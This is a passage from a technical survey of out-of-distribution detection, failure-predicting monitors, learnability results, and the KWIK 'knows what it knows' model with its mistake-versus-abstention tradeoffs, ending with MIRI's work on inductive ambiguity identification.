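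The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. Liu's team instead trained the network to assign low energy to familiar images and high energy to outliers from a huge web collection. The average miss rate fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the optimal solution to this energy objective is equivalent to a two-way classifier between the training images and the sample outliers. Such a detector learns to separate familiar images from those particular outliers, and it has to be tested on other outliers to find out whether it catches them too.

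### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training data

A more direct approach is to model the images themselves. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over images, and a detector can reject any image with a low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The average was 2.389 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.464 for CIFAR-10, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. This makes a typical house number roughly 2^3,300 times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 image.

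Generative models can give images from outside their training data a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. A Glow model trained on clothing photographs did this with handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension for digits against 2.958 for clothing, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood). Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a higher likelihood, but a model trained on house numbers did not do the same for CIFAR-10 images.

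Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixels have roughly the same averages but vary less. For example, suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model fits them perfectly. On other data with mean 0 and variance v, the model's average log density is a constant minus v/2. Data with a variance of 0.25 therefore get a higher average than the training data, and over thousands of pixels the small differences add up. For a restricted version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula that predicts the reversal for any parameter values. The formula also implies that moving an image's pixels towards middle gray should raise its likelihood, and in their tests it did.

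*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) discusses several further explanations. One is that generative models mostly learn how neighboring pixels relate, which differs little between kinds of image. The paper also reports that a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, and failed badly at detecting those textures as OOD.

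Even a perfect model of the training data may not be the best detector. The ideal score compares how likely an image is among OOD images with how likely it is among familiar ones, and p(x) measures only the latter. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD numbers follow one centered on 2, both with variance 1. The exact model of the familiar numbers assigns low probability to values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centered far to the left fits the familiar numbers badly, but it assigns lower probability to larger numbers and reaches an AUROC of 0.92, the highest possible in this example.

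In high dimensions, the points with the highest probability density can be atypical. A vector of 3,072 independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 almost always has a length of about 55, yet the density is highest when every number is 0. A detector could reject unusual lengths instead of low densities. But the average of the 3,072 numbers is usually close to 0, so a detector that checked the average would accept a vector of zeros. The designer therefore has to choose which properties to check. For example, if a training set had equally many dogs and cats, split evenly among 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, a model of breed frequencies would give each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed, which doesn't help detect birds.

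### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues mainly criticize detectors based on classifiers. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it images of dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network never had to learn how dogs differ from cats, since something like fur is presumably enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

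Switching to confidence or energy can't restore the missing distinction, because the network computes its logits from the same features. Confidence also doesn't distinguish ambiguity from novelty. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects tend to get low confidence even though they come from the training distribution, and detectors separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures got high confidence, although no class was right. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the average miss rate for confidence was 66.5%.

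Li's team estimated how much of this error a better score could fix by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses a network's features to separate familiar images from OOD ones. They trained it on images labeled as familiar or OOD, which no real detector has, and tested it on new images of both kinds. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.95, they count the remaining 0.05 as irreducible error because, they argue, the features don't contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

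They attribute much of the remaining error to irrelevant features. When they restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given OOD collection from in-distribution images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection worsened detection of others, so designers can't choose them without knowing what they will need to detect.

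The word "irreducible" is a little strong. A linear oracle can only use flat boundaries, and a curved boundary might separate some of the images it confuses. Earlier layers of the network may also keep information that the last layer discards. The oracle is better read as an estimate of what current kinds of detector could achieve with perfect information.

The usual remedies did not remove the problem:

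- **Ensembles and Bayesian methods** become less uncertain as familiar data accumulate, even about unfamiliar images. In a test with three familiar classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
- **Scale** helps, but slowly. Even for a very large vision transformer with internet-scale pretraining, the irreducible error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000.
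- **Outlier exposure** improved the detection of most unseen classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs it used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes with a changed appearance.
- **An extra class for "none of these"** worked only near its examples. A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "none". It then recognized bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.

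### The case for using detectors anyway

The same 2025 measurements offer some support for OOD detection. The miss rate for confidence fell from 83% with the smallest ImageNet network in the study to 56% with the large vision transformer on ImageNet-OOD, and from 71% to 48% on textures. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability lowered the transformer's rates to 45% and 34%. Its irreducible error was a little over 5%, so its features contained most of the information that a detector would need. The dog test used a network with only three classes, which has to learn far less than one that must tell apart 1,000 classes, including many dogs and cats.

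Across 54 networks, detection generally improved with accuracy on familiar images. It improved especially sharply when the pretraining data included ImageNet-21K, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Pretraining on that collection is close to cheating on a test of novelty detection, but a designer might still welcome the result, because broad pretraining leaves fewer things for which the network has no features.

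Even a mediocre detector can be useful, depending on how much is lost by abstaining and how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector catches half of the OOD inputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the familiar ones. It raises one false alarm for every ten correct ones if half of all inputs are OOD, but about 100 false alarms for every correct one if only one input in 1,000 is OOD.

### When detection is learnable

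Theory gives some idea of why detectors can do well on benchmarks and fail elsewhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a family of possible situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and one of OOD inputs. The learner trains only on labeled familiar examples, then must classify familiar inputs and flag OOD ones in a mixture of the two.

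Detection is learnable for a family of situations if some algorithm, given enough examples, comes as close as desired to the lowest average loss that its set of candidate rules allows. The same number of examples must be enough for every situation in the family, whatever the OOD inputs are. A second version of the definition uses AUROC instead of loss.

If the family includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable with any set of rules that offers a real choice. One reason is overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are A or B, equally often, and OOD inputs are always B. No rule can be right about every B, and the best rule depends on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up 10% of all inputs, the best rule accepts B and is wrong 10% of the time. If they make up 60%, then 20% of all inputs are familiar Bs and 60% are OOD Bs, so the best rule rejects B and is wrong 20% of the time.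 The training examples are all familiar inputs, which look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two rules.

A learner can fail to detect OOD inputs even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a gap somewhere, and all OOD inputs lie in the middle of the gap. After 100 examples, neighboring examples are about 0.01 apart, so a gap of 0.0001 would be impossible to notice. A learner that accepts inputs between its examples also accepts the OOD inputs, while one that rejects everything between them rejects almost every new familiar input. More examples don't solve this if the gap can always be narrower.

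Fang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity. In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. They show that for fully connected neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image can take 256^3,072 values, so meeting it doesn't help in practice.

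They had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some rule in the set makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved this. They also studied a weaker goal, nonuniform learnability, in which the algorithm may keep drawing examples until it is ready to stop, and the number can depend on the distribution. Non-overlap alone doesn't guarantee even that, but further assumptions help:

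| Assumption in addition to non-overlap | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Familiar and OOD inputs are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known maximum size |
| Either distribution has a density that changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs fit in a region of known maximum size |
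| Familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex region, and familiar inputs have a density, so they can't pile up on its edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

These assumptions help in the example with the gap. A minimum distance rules out narrow gaps, and a convex region has no gaps. If the density of familiar inputs is smooth, it must fall gradually towards the edges of a gap, so a learner can reject sparse areas while wrongly rejecting few familiar inputs. If the density of OOD inputs is smooth, few of them can lie in a narrow gap.

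If there is a minimum distance τ between familiar and OOD inputs, a simple learner can accept a new input when a training example lies within τ of it and reject everything else. Some agents use a similar distance to decide when to ask for help. The learner never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. But it can need an enormous number of examples. With ten features that each range from 0 to 1 and a τ of 0.1, dividing every range into tenths makes 10 billion cells, and networks often have hundreds of features.

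Unfamiliar images must also be far from the training images in the space the detector uses. Photographs of dogs and cats look different to people, but they overlap in the feature space of the airplane, cat and truck classifier.

Another positive result assumes that only finitely many familiar distributions are possible and that the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule is nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of OOD input that might accompany them. Fang's team concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That seems plausible, but familiar examples can't confirm it, as the example with the gap shows.

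### Does the detector share the classifier's blind spots?

A natural objection to OOD detection is that if a classifier fails on a new kind of image because its training data left out something important, a detector trained on the same data may fail on that image too. A second detector to check the first would have the same weakness, and so would any added after it.

The dog test is a clear case of this, since the detector used the classifier's features and so missed what the classifier missed. Testing the detector doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that without representative examples of what lies outside a system's intended use, designers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms but not what share of such cases it catches.

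A detector can, however, generalize beyond the outliers in its training. Diers and Pigorsch trained one to separate a network's outputs on familiar images from its outputs on photographs of food, and report that it also detected images from other unfamiliar collections. But outlier exposure failed on handwritten digits, which shows that this generalization has limits, and nobody can tell in advance which new inputs a detector will miss.

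The key measure is how often the classifier and the detector fail on the same input. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs. If the detector misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all inputs lead to an undetected error. If it tends to fail where the classifier does and misses 90% of the errors, the figure is 9%. Using a separate model doesn't guarantee less overlap. Glow, a generative model separate from any classifier, still assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training data.

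Information from a source other than the images is more promising. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* gives the example of a driving component intended for use in Germany. If half of the cases outside its intended use occur abroad, and the system can detect 99% of those, this check alone catches 49.5% of all cases outside the intended use, even when the camera images look ordinary. The check does not detect strange situations inside Germany, and someone has to estimate what share of the cases occur abroad.

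Familiar data alone can't establish that a detector works, as the objection says, but this doesn't mean that every detector built from such data must fail. The learner that accepts inputs within τ of an example uses only familiar data, and it works whenever its distance assumption is true. The designer still needs some independent reason to believe that assumption.

### Predicting failure instead of unfamiliarity

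Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that OOD detection has the wrong target. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. An ideal monitor would accept exactly those inputs and reject all others, whether or not they resemble the training data. The scope depends on the network, so a more accurate network needs a monitor that rejects fewer inputs.

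This definition removes the need to decide where OOD begins. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. None of these steps is an obvious boundary. If a factor of 2 counts as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects every image brightened by that factor, including the four in five that the network classifies correctly.

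One study tested how well perfect OOD detection would protect a system, using 27 OOD collections and two networks for each. Knowing the source of every image made it possible to simulate a detector that never confuses familiar and OOD images, and to count how many of the network's errors it would catch. The detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests with unseen classes, all of them on familiar images. These tests should be its best case, because the network can't be right about any unseen class. It missed more when the OOD images were distorted versions of familiar ones or contained small changes meant to fool the network.

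Even the 7% depends on having many OOD images. If a network is right on 93.7% of familiar images and wrong on every OOD image, it makes 10,630 errors on 10,000 of each, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of them. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 OOD ones, the network makes 730 errors, and the detector catches only 14% because most errors are on familiar images when OOD images are rare.

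The choice of target also affected how six real monitors compared. The one that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out at OOD detection. Someone who wants to predict errors can also fit a monitor differently, by leaving out training images that the network itself gets wrong. One network got only 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images wrong. Across all the tests, leaving such images out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

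Several later studies have adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, treats OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for the model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether the internal features the output normally relies on are present, and discards the output if they aren't. This could catch a normal-looking image that gets a confident answer without those features. It would probably not help with the dogs, because the features for "cat" are present in them.

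An agent has good reason to predict failures rather than detect unfamiliar situations, because under Chow's rule unfamiliarity matters only if it changes the chance of success. But the agent still lacks labels for those situations. Guérin's team says that detectors for the two purposes work in the same way and differ only in how researchers evaluate them.

OOD scores are still useful as a warning that an estimated chance of success may not apply. Suppose an agent should act only when its chance of success is above 80%, and it estimates 90%. In a familiar situation, where past results support the estimate, it should act. In an unfamiliar one, its designer might think there is only a 50% chance that the estimate holds, and that otherwise the chance of success is 50%. The overall chance of success is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent should abstain.

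## The KWIK learner, which may say "I don't know" but may not be wrong

In the KWIK ("knows what it knows") model, a learner that abstains then sees the right answer, so an unfamiliar input can become familiar. The detectors in the last section reject such inputs without learning from them. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the model mainly for agents that have to explore their surroundings.

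The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, each of which gives an output for every possible input. The environment secretly picks one of them as the truth. Each round then has up to four steps:

1. The environment chooses an input x, whose correct output is y.
2. The learner either states an output or abstains.
3. If it states an output, that output must be within ε of y. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure.
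4. If it abstains, it observes y, or a noisy measurement of y.

A KWIK algorithm must keep the chance of a failed run to at most δ. It must also keep the total number of abstentions below a bound, since otherwise it could succeed by always abstaining. Both requirements apply even if an adversary picks the target function and the inputs.

Two older models of learning make different demands:

| Model | Where inputs come from | When the learner sees right answers | What it must achieve |
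|---|---|---|---|
| PAC ("probably approximately correct") | A fixed distribution | During an initial training period | A low error rate afterwards, on the same distribution |
| Mistake-bound | An adversary | After each mistake | A bounded number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each abstention | No inaccurate answers and a bounded number of abstentions |

A PAC guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes. A mistake-bound learner can handle any inputs, but nobody knows when it will make its next mistake. A KWIK algorithm can be turned into a mistake-bound one by having it guess whenever it would have abstained, so the bound on abstentions becomes a bound on mistakes. Converting a mistake-bound algorithm into a KWIK one can make the bound exponentially larger.

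### A navigation problem

Li and colleagues motivate the model with an agent that repeatedly travels from one end of a small network to the other by one of three paths. Every edge has a vector of three numbers, which the agent knows. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w = [1, 2, 0], which the agent doesn't know. An edge with the vector [0, 1, 1], for example, costs 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The agent observes the cost of each edge it crosses.

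| Path | Edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper gives the cost of the bottom path once as 15 and once as 14. Its own arithmetic yields 14.)

Suppose the agent starts with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Any weight vector fits these data if its first number is 1 and the other two add up to 2. An agent that has to settle on one might well choose [1, 1, 1], which makes the middle path appear to have the lowest cost. It then takes the middle path again and collects the same data. Its predictions for that path are all correct, so checking them against its own experience will never reveal that the top path costs less.

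A KWIK agent instead works out which costs follow from the data. Since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is. The edge [0, 0, 0] must cost nothing, so the bottom path costs 14 and isn't worth trying. But no combination of the two observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the agent knows it can't yet work out the cost of the top path. It assumes for now that the unknown edges are free, which makes the top path look cheapest, at 12, and tries it. The edges turn out to be free. With three independent vectors the agent can now solve for w, and it takes the top path from then on.

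If each vector has d numbers, such an agent takes a suboptimal path at most d times. On each trip, it either follows the best path or learns the cost of a vector that isn't a linear combination of the earlier ones, and there can be at most d such vectors.

### Enumeration and the version space

If H is finite and the answers contain no noise, a KWIK learner can use the enumeration algorithm. It keeps the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with all the data seen so far. When an input arrives, it computes what each of these hypotheses predicts. If they all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains, observes the right answer and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

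The algorithm is never wrong, because the true hypothesis always stays in the version space and the algorithm answers only when all the hypotheses there agree. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar in which one patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever they come, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who is who. If the patrons are Ann, Bob and Carl, there are six hypotheses. When all three come, the algorithm can predict a quiet evening before it has any data, because the peacemaker must be among them. When Ann comes alone, two hypotheses predict a fight and four don't, so it abstains. If a fight breaks out, Ann must be the instigator, and two hypotheses are left, with Bob or Carl as the peacemaker. The algorithm can already predict that Bob alone will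 cause no trouble. It abstains once more, the first time Ann comes with just one of the others, and the outcome of that evening leaves only one hypothesis.

The learner abstained twice here, and the bound is five. With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so the learner would abstain at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the outcome for each possible group might abstain 1,024 times.

A version space also avoids the false agreement that Young found among separately trained networks. In Young's toy case, both values of the hidden bit fit the training data, so both stay in the version space and a KWIK learner abstains at input 1.

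H can be infinite, as it is for linear functions of d variables. Without noise, the argument from the navigation problem limits the learner to d abstentions on these functions. Noise makes learning much slower, because an observation no longer gives the function's exact value. To estimate a biased coin's chance of heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the learner has to abstain about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) times. At 95% confidence, that is 185 times for an error of at most 0.1 and about 18,400 for 0.01. For noisy linear functions, the bound is about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it grows 8-fold when the number of variables doubles and 16-fold when the permitted error is halved.

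### Exploring what is unknown

These bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that depends on what the learner does, which is the main reason the model suits agents. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so there is no fixed distribution for a PAC guarantee to cover. The agent on the middle path could have gathered a million observations there without learning anything about the top path.

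Li and colleagues built the model around a step they found in several existing algorithms, including Rmax (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). Rmax estimates what each action does in each state. It treats an estimate as known once there are enough observations to make it accurate, and until then it plans as if the action led to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore either does nearly as well as possible with what it knows or heads for something unknown and learns about it. Because the number of unknowns is limited, the agent does much worse than the best policy on only a limited number of time steps.

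This is the opposite of caution, because the agent treats its ignorance as a reason to act. Li and colleagues call zero "a safe thing to assume" for the cost of the unknown edges. That is true in their network, where the worst outcome is one expensive trip. But a robot that assumed the best about an unfamiliar staircase would try to go down it and could be damaged.

The KWIK learner only reports which costs are known and leaves the decision to the rest of the agent, so a designer could reverse the assumption. If the agent assumes that each unknown edge costs 3, the top path appears to cost 18, and the agent stays on the middle path forever, like the one that guessed. It can identify which costs are unknown, but it never finds out whether the top path is better.

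The problem with the KWIK model is that the learner always gets the right answer when it abstains. An exploring agent gets the answer by trying the action, but a cautious agent that refuses to try it has to get the answer from someone else, such as a mentor.

### The price of never being wrong

Forbidding even one mistake can make a simple concept take exponentially many abstentions to learn. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the example of singletons, where the inputs are strings of n bits and exactly one string is positive. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "negative" every time until the positive string arrives, and that one mistake shows it which string is positive. A KWIK learner has to abstain on every new string until it has seen the positive one or ruled out all but one, which can take 2^n − 1 abstentions, or 1,048,575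 for 20 bits.

Whether the single mistake is acceptable depends on what the positive string stands for. A mistake hardly matters if the string is the one customer in a million who gets a discount. But if it is the one command in a million that wipes a database, the designer wanted to prevent exactly that mistake, and the only alternative in this model is for someone to check up to a million commands.

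Singletons aren't a freak case. Li and colleagues mention rules that require several conditions to hold at once. With n possible conditions, a mistake-bound learner needs at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that means 41 mistakes or something like a million abstentions. (Some later work gives up the ban on mistakes, and lets the learner see a batch of unlabeled test inputs before it answers.)

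Sayedi and colleagues asked how much a learner gains if it may make a few mistakes. They consider yes-or-no questions and let the learner see the right answer after every round. With one permitted mistake, a simple algorithm counts how many hypotheses in the version space predict each answer and looks at the smaller group:

- If the smaller group has at least √|H| members, the algorithm abstains. Whichever answer is right, at least √|H| hypotheses drop out, so this can happen at most √|H| times.
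- If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, the algorithm gives the larger group's answer. If that is wrong, only the smaller group remains, and enumeration can finish the job with fewer than √|H| further abstentions.

The total is at most 2√|H|, or 2,000 for a million hypotheses. Adjusting the threshold as the version space shrinks reduces it to about √(2|H|), or about 1,400. When the learner was not allowed the one mistake, the general bound was 999,999.

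The adjustment comes from a well-known puzzle. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a 100-story building from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, they would have to try every floor in turn, because a break ends the search. With two, they can use the first egg for large steps and the second for single floors within the last step. Steps of ten floors need at most 19 drops. Starting at floor 14 and then going up by 13, 12, 11 and so on needs at most 14 drops, close to √(2 × 100), because each step is one floor shorter to make up for the drop already used.

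An abstention is like a drop that the egg survives, which rules out a whole block of floors, while a mistake is like a break, which uses up an egg but leaves only a small block to search. Searching with the last egg is like enumeration, which the learner uses when it has no mistakes left. Learning with |H| hypotheses and k permitted mistakes therefore resembles searching |H| floors with k + 1 eggs, and Sayedi and colleagues get a general bound of (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions.

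Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible algorithm for any H and k, at least among those that don't choose at random. For each possible reply to an input, it computes how many more mistakes and abstentions an adversary could force afterwards, and it gives the reply for which that number is smallest. For finite H, mistakes and abstentions together never exceed the largest t for which

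C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of t. No algorithm can improve on this when the hypotheses are thresholds, such as "positive up to 37 and negative above". For a million hypotheses, the two formulas give:

| Permitted mistakes | Abstentions, by the general bound | Mistakes and abstentions together, by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
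| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |

Permitting a first mistake reduces the number of abstentions far more than permitting any later one. Suppose one mistake does as much harm as 100 abstentions. Permitting three mistakes then gives the lowest worst-case total harm, equivalent to 367 abstentions, though permitting two is nearly as good, at 379. Banning all mistakes is the best choice only if a mistake is about as bad as a million abstentions, which could be true of an error that nobody can undo.

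All these algorithms must track the whole version space, which is impractical when H is large. Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for one common kind of rule. Suppose a machine has 100 possible faults, some of which trigger an alarm. When no known trigger is present, the algorithm abstains if exactly one of the faults present is of unknown type, and predicts an alarm if two or more are. After an abstention, the correct answer shows whether the unknown fault is a trigger. If a predicted alarm doesn't sound, all the faults present are harmless. So each mistake reveals the type of at least two faults and each abstention reveals the type of one, which means a run with M mistakes has at most 100 − 2M abstentions.

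### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Everything so far assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses in H. Suppose that Ann and Bob are both instigators, which none of the six hypotheses allows. Ann comes alone, the algorithm abstains, and a fight breaks out. In both of the remaining hypotheses, Ann is the only instigator, so when Bob comes alone, the algorithm wrongly predicts a quiet evening.

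The KWIK learner fails here for the same reason as the classifier that took dogs for cats, because it can't represent the difference that matters. Recovery is harder for the KWIK learner because, under the original protocol, it sees outcomes only after abstaining, so it wouldn't find out about Bob's fight. Li and colleagues also require the bound on abstentions to hold when the truth lies outside H. In that case, the learner can't guarantee accuracy and may make any number of wrong predictions.

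They left open the unrealizable case, in which even the best hypothesis may be somewhat inaccurate. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends the model to this case and shows that an efficient learner still yields an efficient exploring agent. But learning can be much slower, even for simple problems. With linear hypotheses, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of variables.

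Zhang and Chaudhuri found a sharper limit for yes-or-no questions. They assume that some hypothesis in H is right on all but at most l inputs, which can be anywhere. They prove that in some cases, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes can't guarantee any finite bound on how many times it abstains.

To see why, suppose H contains only "every command is safe", but there may be one exception. A learner that must never be wrong can't call any new command safe, since it could be the exception. Each time the learner abstains, the adversary can reveal that the command was safe and present another, forever. If there may be l exceptions and the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, the adversary first uses up the mistakes and then does the same thing. Answering at random doesn't help the learner.

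A learner that is allowed l or more mistakes can do much better. For a million hypotheses and two exceptions, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on the total number of mistakes and abstentions is about 10,900 if the learner may make three mistakes, and about 520 if it may make five. So when H is slightly wrong, the difficulty comes from requiring zero errors. That is awkward for safety, because zero errors was the model's attraction.

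### Inductive ambiguity identification

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) is a paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes at all after a certain period, and they cite KWIK as a precedent. They expected AI systems to learn what people want from examples, so a system would have to detect cases in which its training data leave the right answer highly underdetermined, and ask a person about them. They call this inductive ambiguity identification.

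Their illustration is an old story about a neural network that the US Army supposedly trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well because it had learned to recognize brightness: all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. The story may be a fable, but Taylor and colleagues report a similar case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to identify bugs on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles, which differed because the staff had prepared the slides on different days.

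A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would keep both, since both fit the training photographs. The two hypotheses give different labels for an American tank in sunshine, so the learner abstains and a person supplies the label. It can do this without having seen such photographs in training. Taylor and colleagues contrast this with methods that are guaranteed to be right 95% of the time, which aren't enough if even one error would be very harmful. Those methods also assume that new data resemble the old, which may stop being true if an enemy hears about the classifier and starts to disguise its tanks.

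Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as small finite ones or linear functions of a few variables. They saw the realizability assumption as an even bigger obstacle, because no set of hypotheses that fits in a computer is likely to contain an exact description of the world.

A learner that can ask questions also won't necessarily ask useful ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on a website about AI alignment, describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to identify tanks by brightness. To find the exact threshold, it shows the user patches of random pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't understand what is happening and labels them "not tanks", from which the classifier learns that only very bright pictures count as tanks. It asks only about brightness because all its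 hypotheses are about brightness. The designer wants it to detect that the examples could illustrate more than one idea.

A commenter on the Arbital page objected that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about the unusual picture, so the hard part would be making it care. Another replied that a system can't rely on this while it is still learning what a "user" is and what users want. The objection has some force for a system that already understands people broadly, since its hypotheses would include the idea of a tank. But such a system would still need a reason to ask instead of using the simplest rule that fits.

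MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk that Taylor gave in 2016, describes an attempt to weaken realizability with a Bayesian version. The learner has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every possible rule f for labeling inputs. There is also an unknown "true" prior P, from which the world draws the actual rule. The learner should do almost as well as if it knew P. This would be impossible if Q and P could differ in any way at all, so Taylor assumes that Q contains a "grain of truth":

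Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

If k is 100 and the true prior P gives some rule a probability of 30%, the learner's prior Q must give it at least 0.3%. Equivalently, Q is a mixture in which P has a weight of at least 1/k and the rest can be arbitrarily wrong.

The assumption is useful because any outcome is at most k times as likely under P as under Q. With k = 100, a learner that keeps the probability of a catastrophe below 0.01% under Q keeps the true probability below 1%. The worse the prior might be, the larger k must be, and the more often the learner must abstain because of possibilities it considers unlikely. If Q gives the actual rule zero probability, the assumption fails for every k, just as realizability fails when the truth isn't in H. The learner can't determine k from its data, so someone has to judge how wrong the prior might be.

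Taylor's initial results suggested that a learner could do fairly well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophes, at least in some cases, such as labeling inputs that arrive one at a time. The work was unfinished when MIRI published the talk. The follow-ups MIRI lists include work by Taylor and Ryan Carey on learners that detect bias, and on agents that repeatedly choose among actions, some of which may be catastrophic.

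## Rejectron and SeqRejectron, which abstain under arbitrary shift

A KWIK learner may have to abstain an enormous number of times because an adversary can choose its inputs. If the inputs come from one fixed distribution instead, the same cautious rule can get by with few abstentions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied a learner that trains on m labeled examples and then, like the enumeration algorithm, answers only where its whole version space agrees. It is never wrong, and for a finite set H of hypotheses they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ its coverage is at least

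1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

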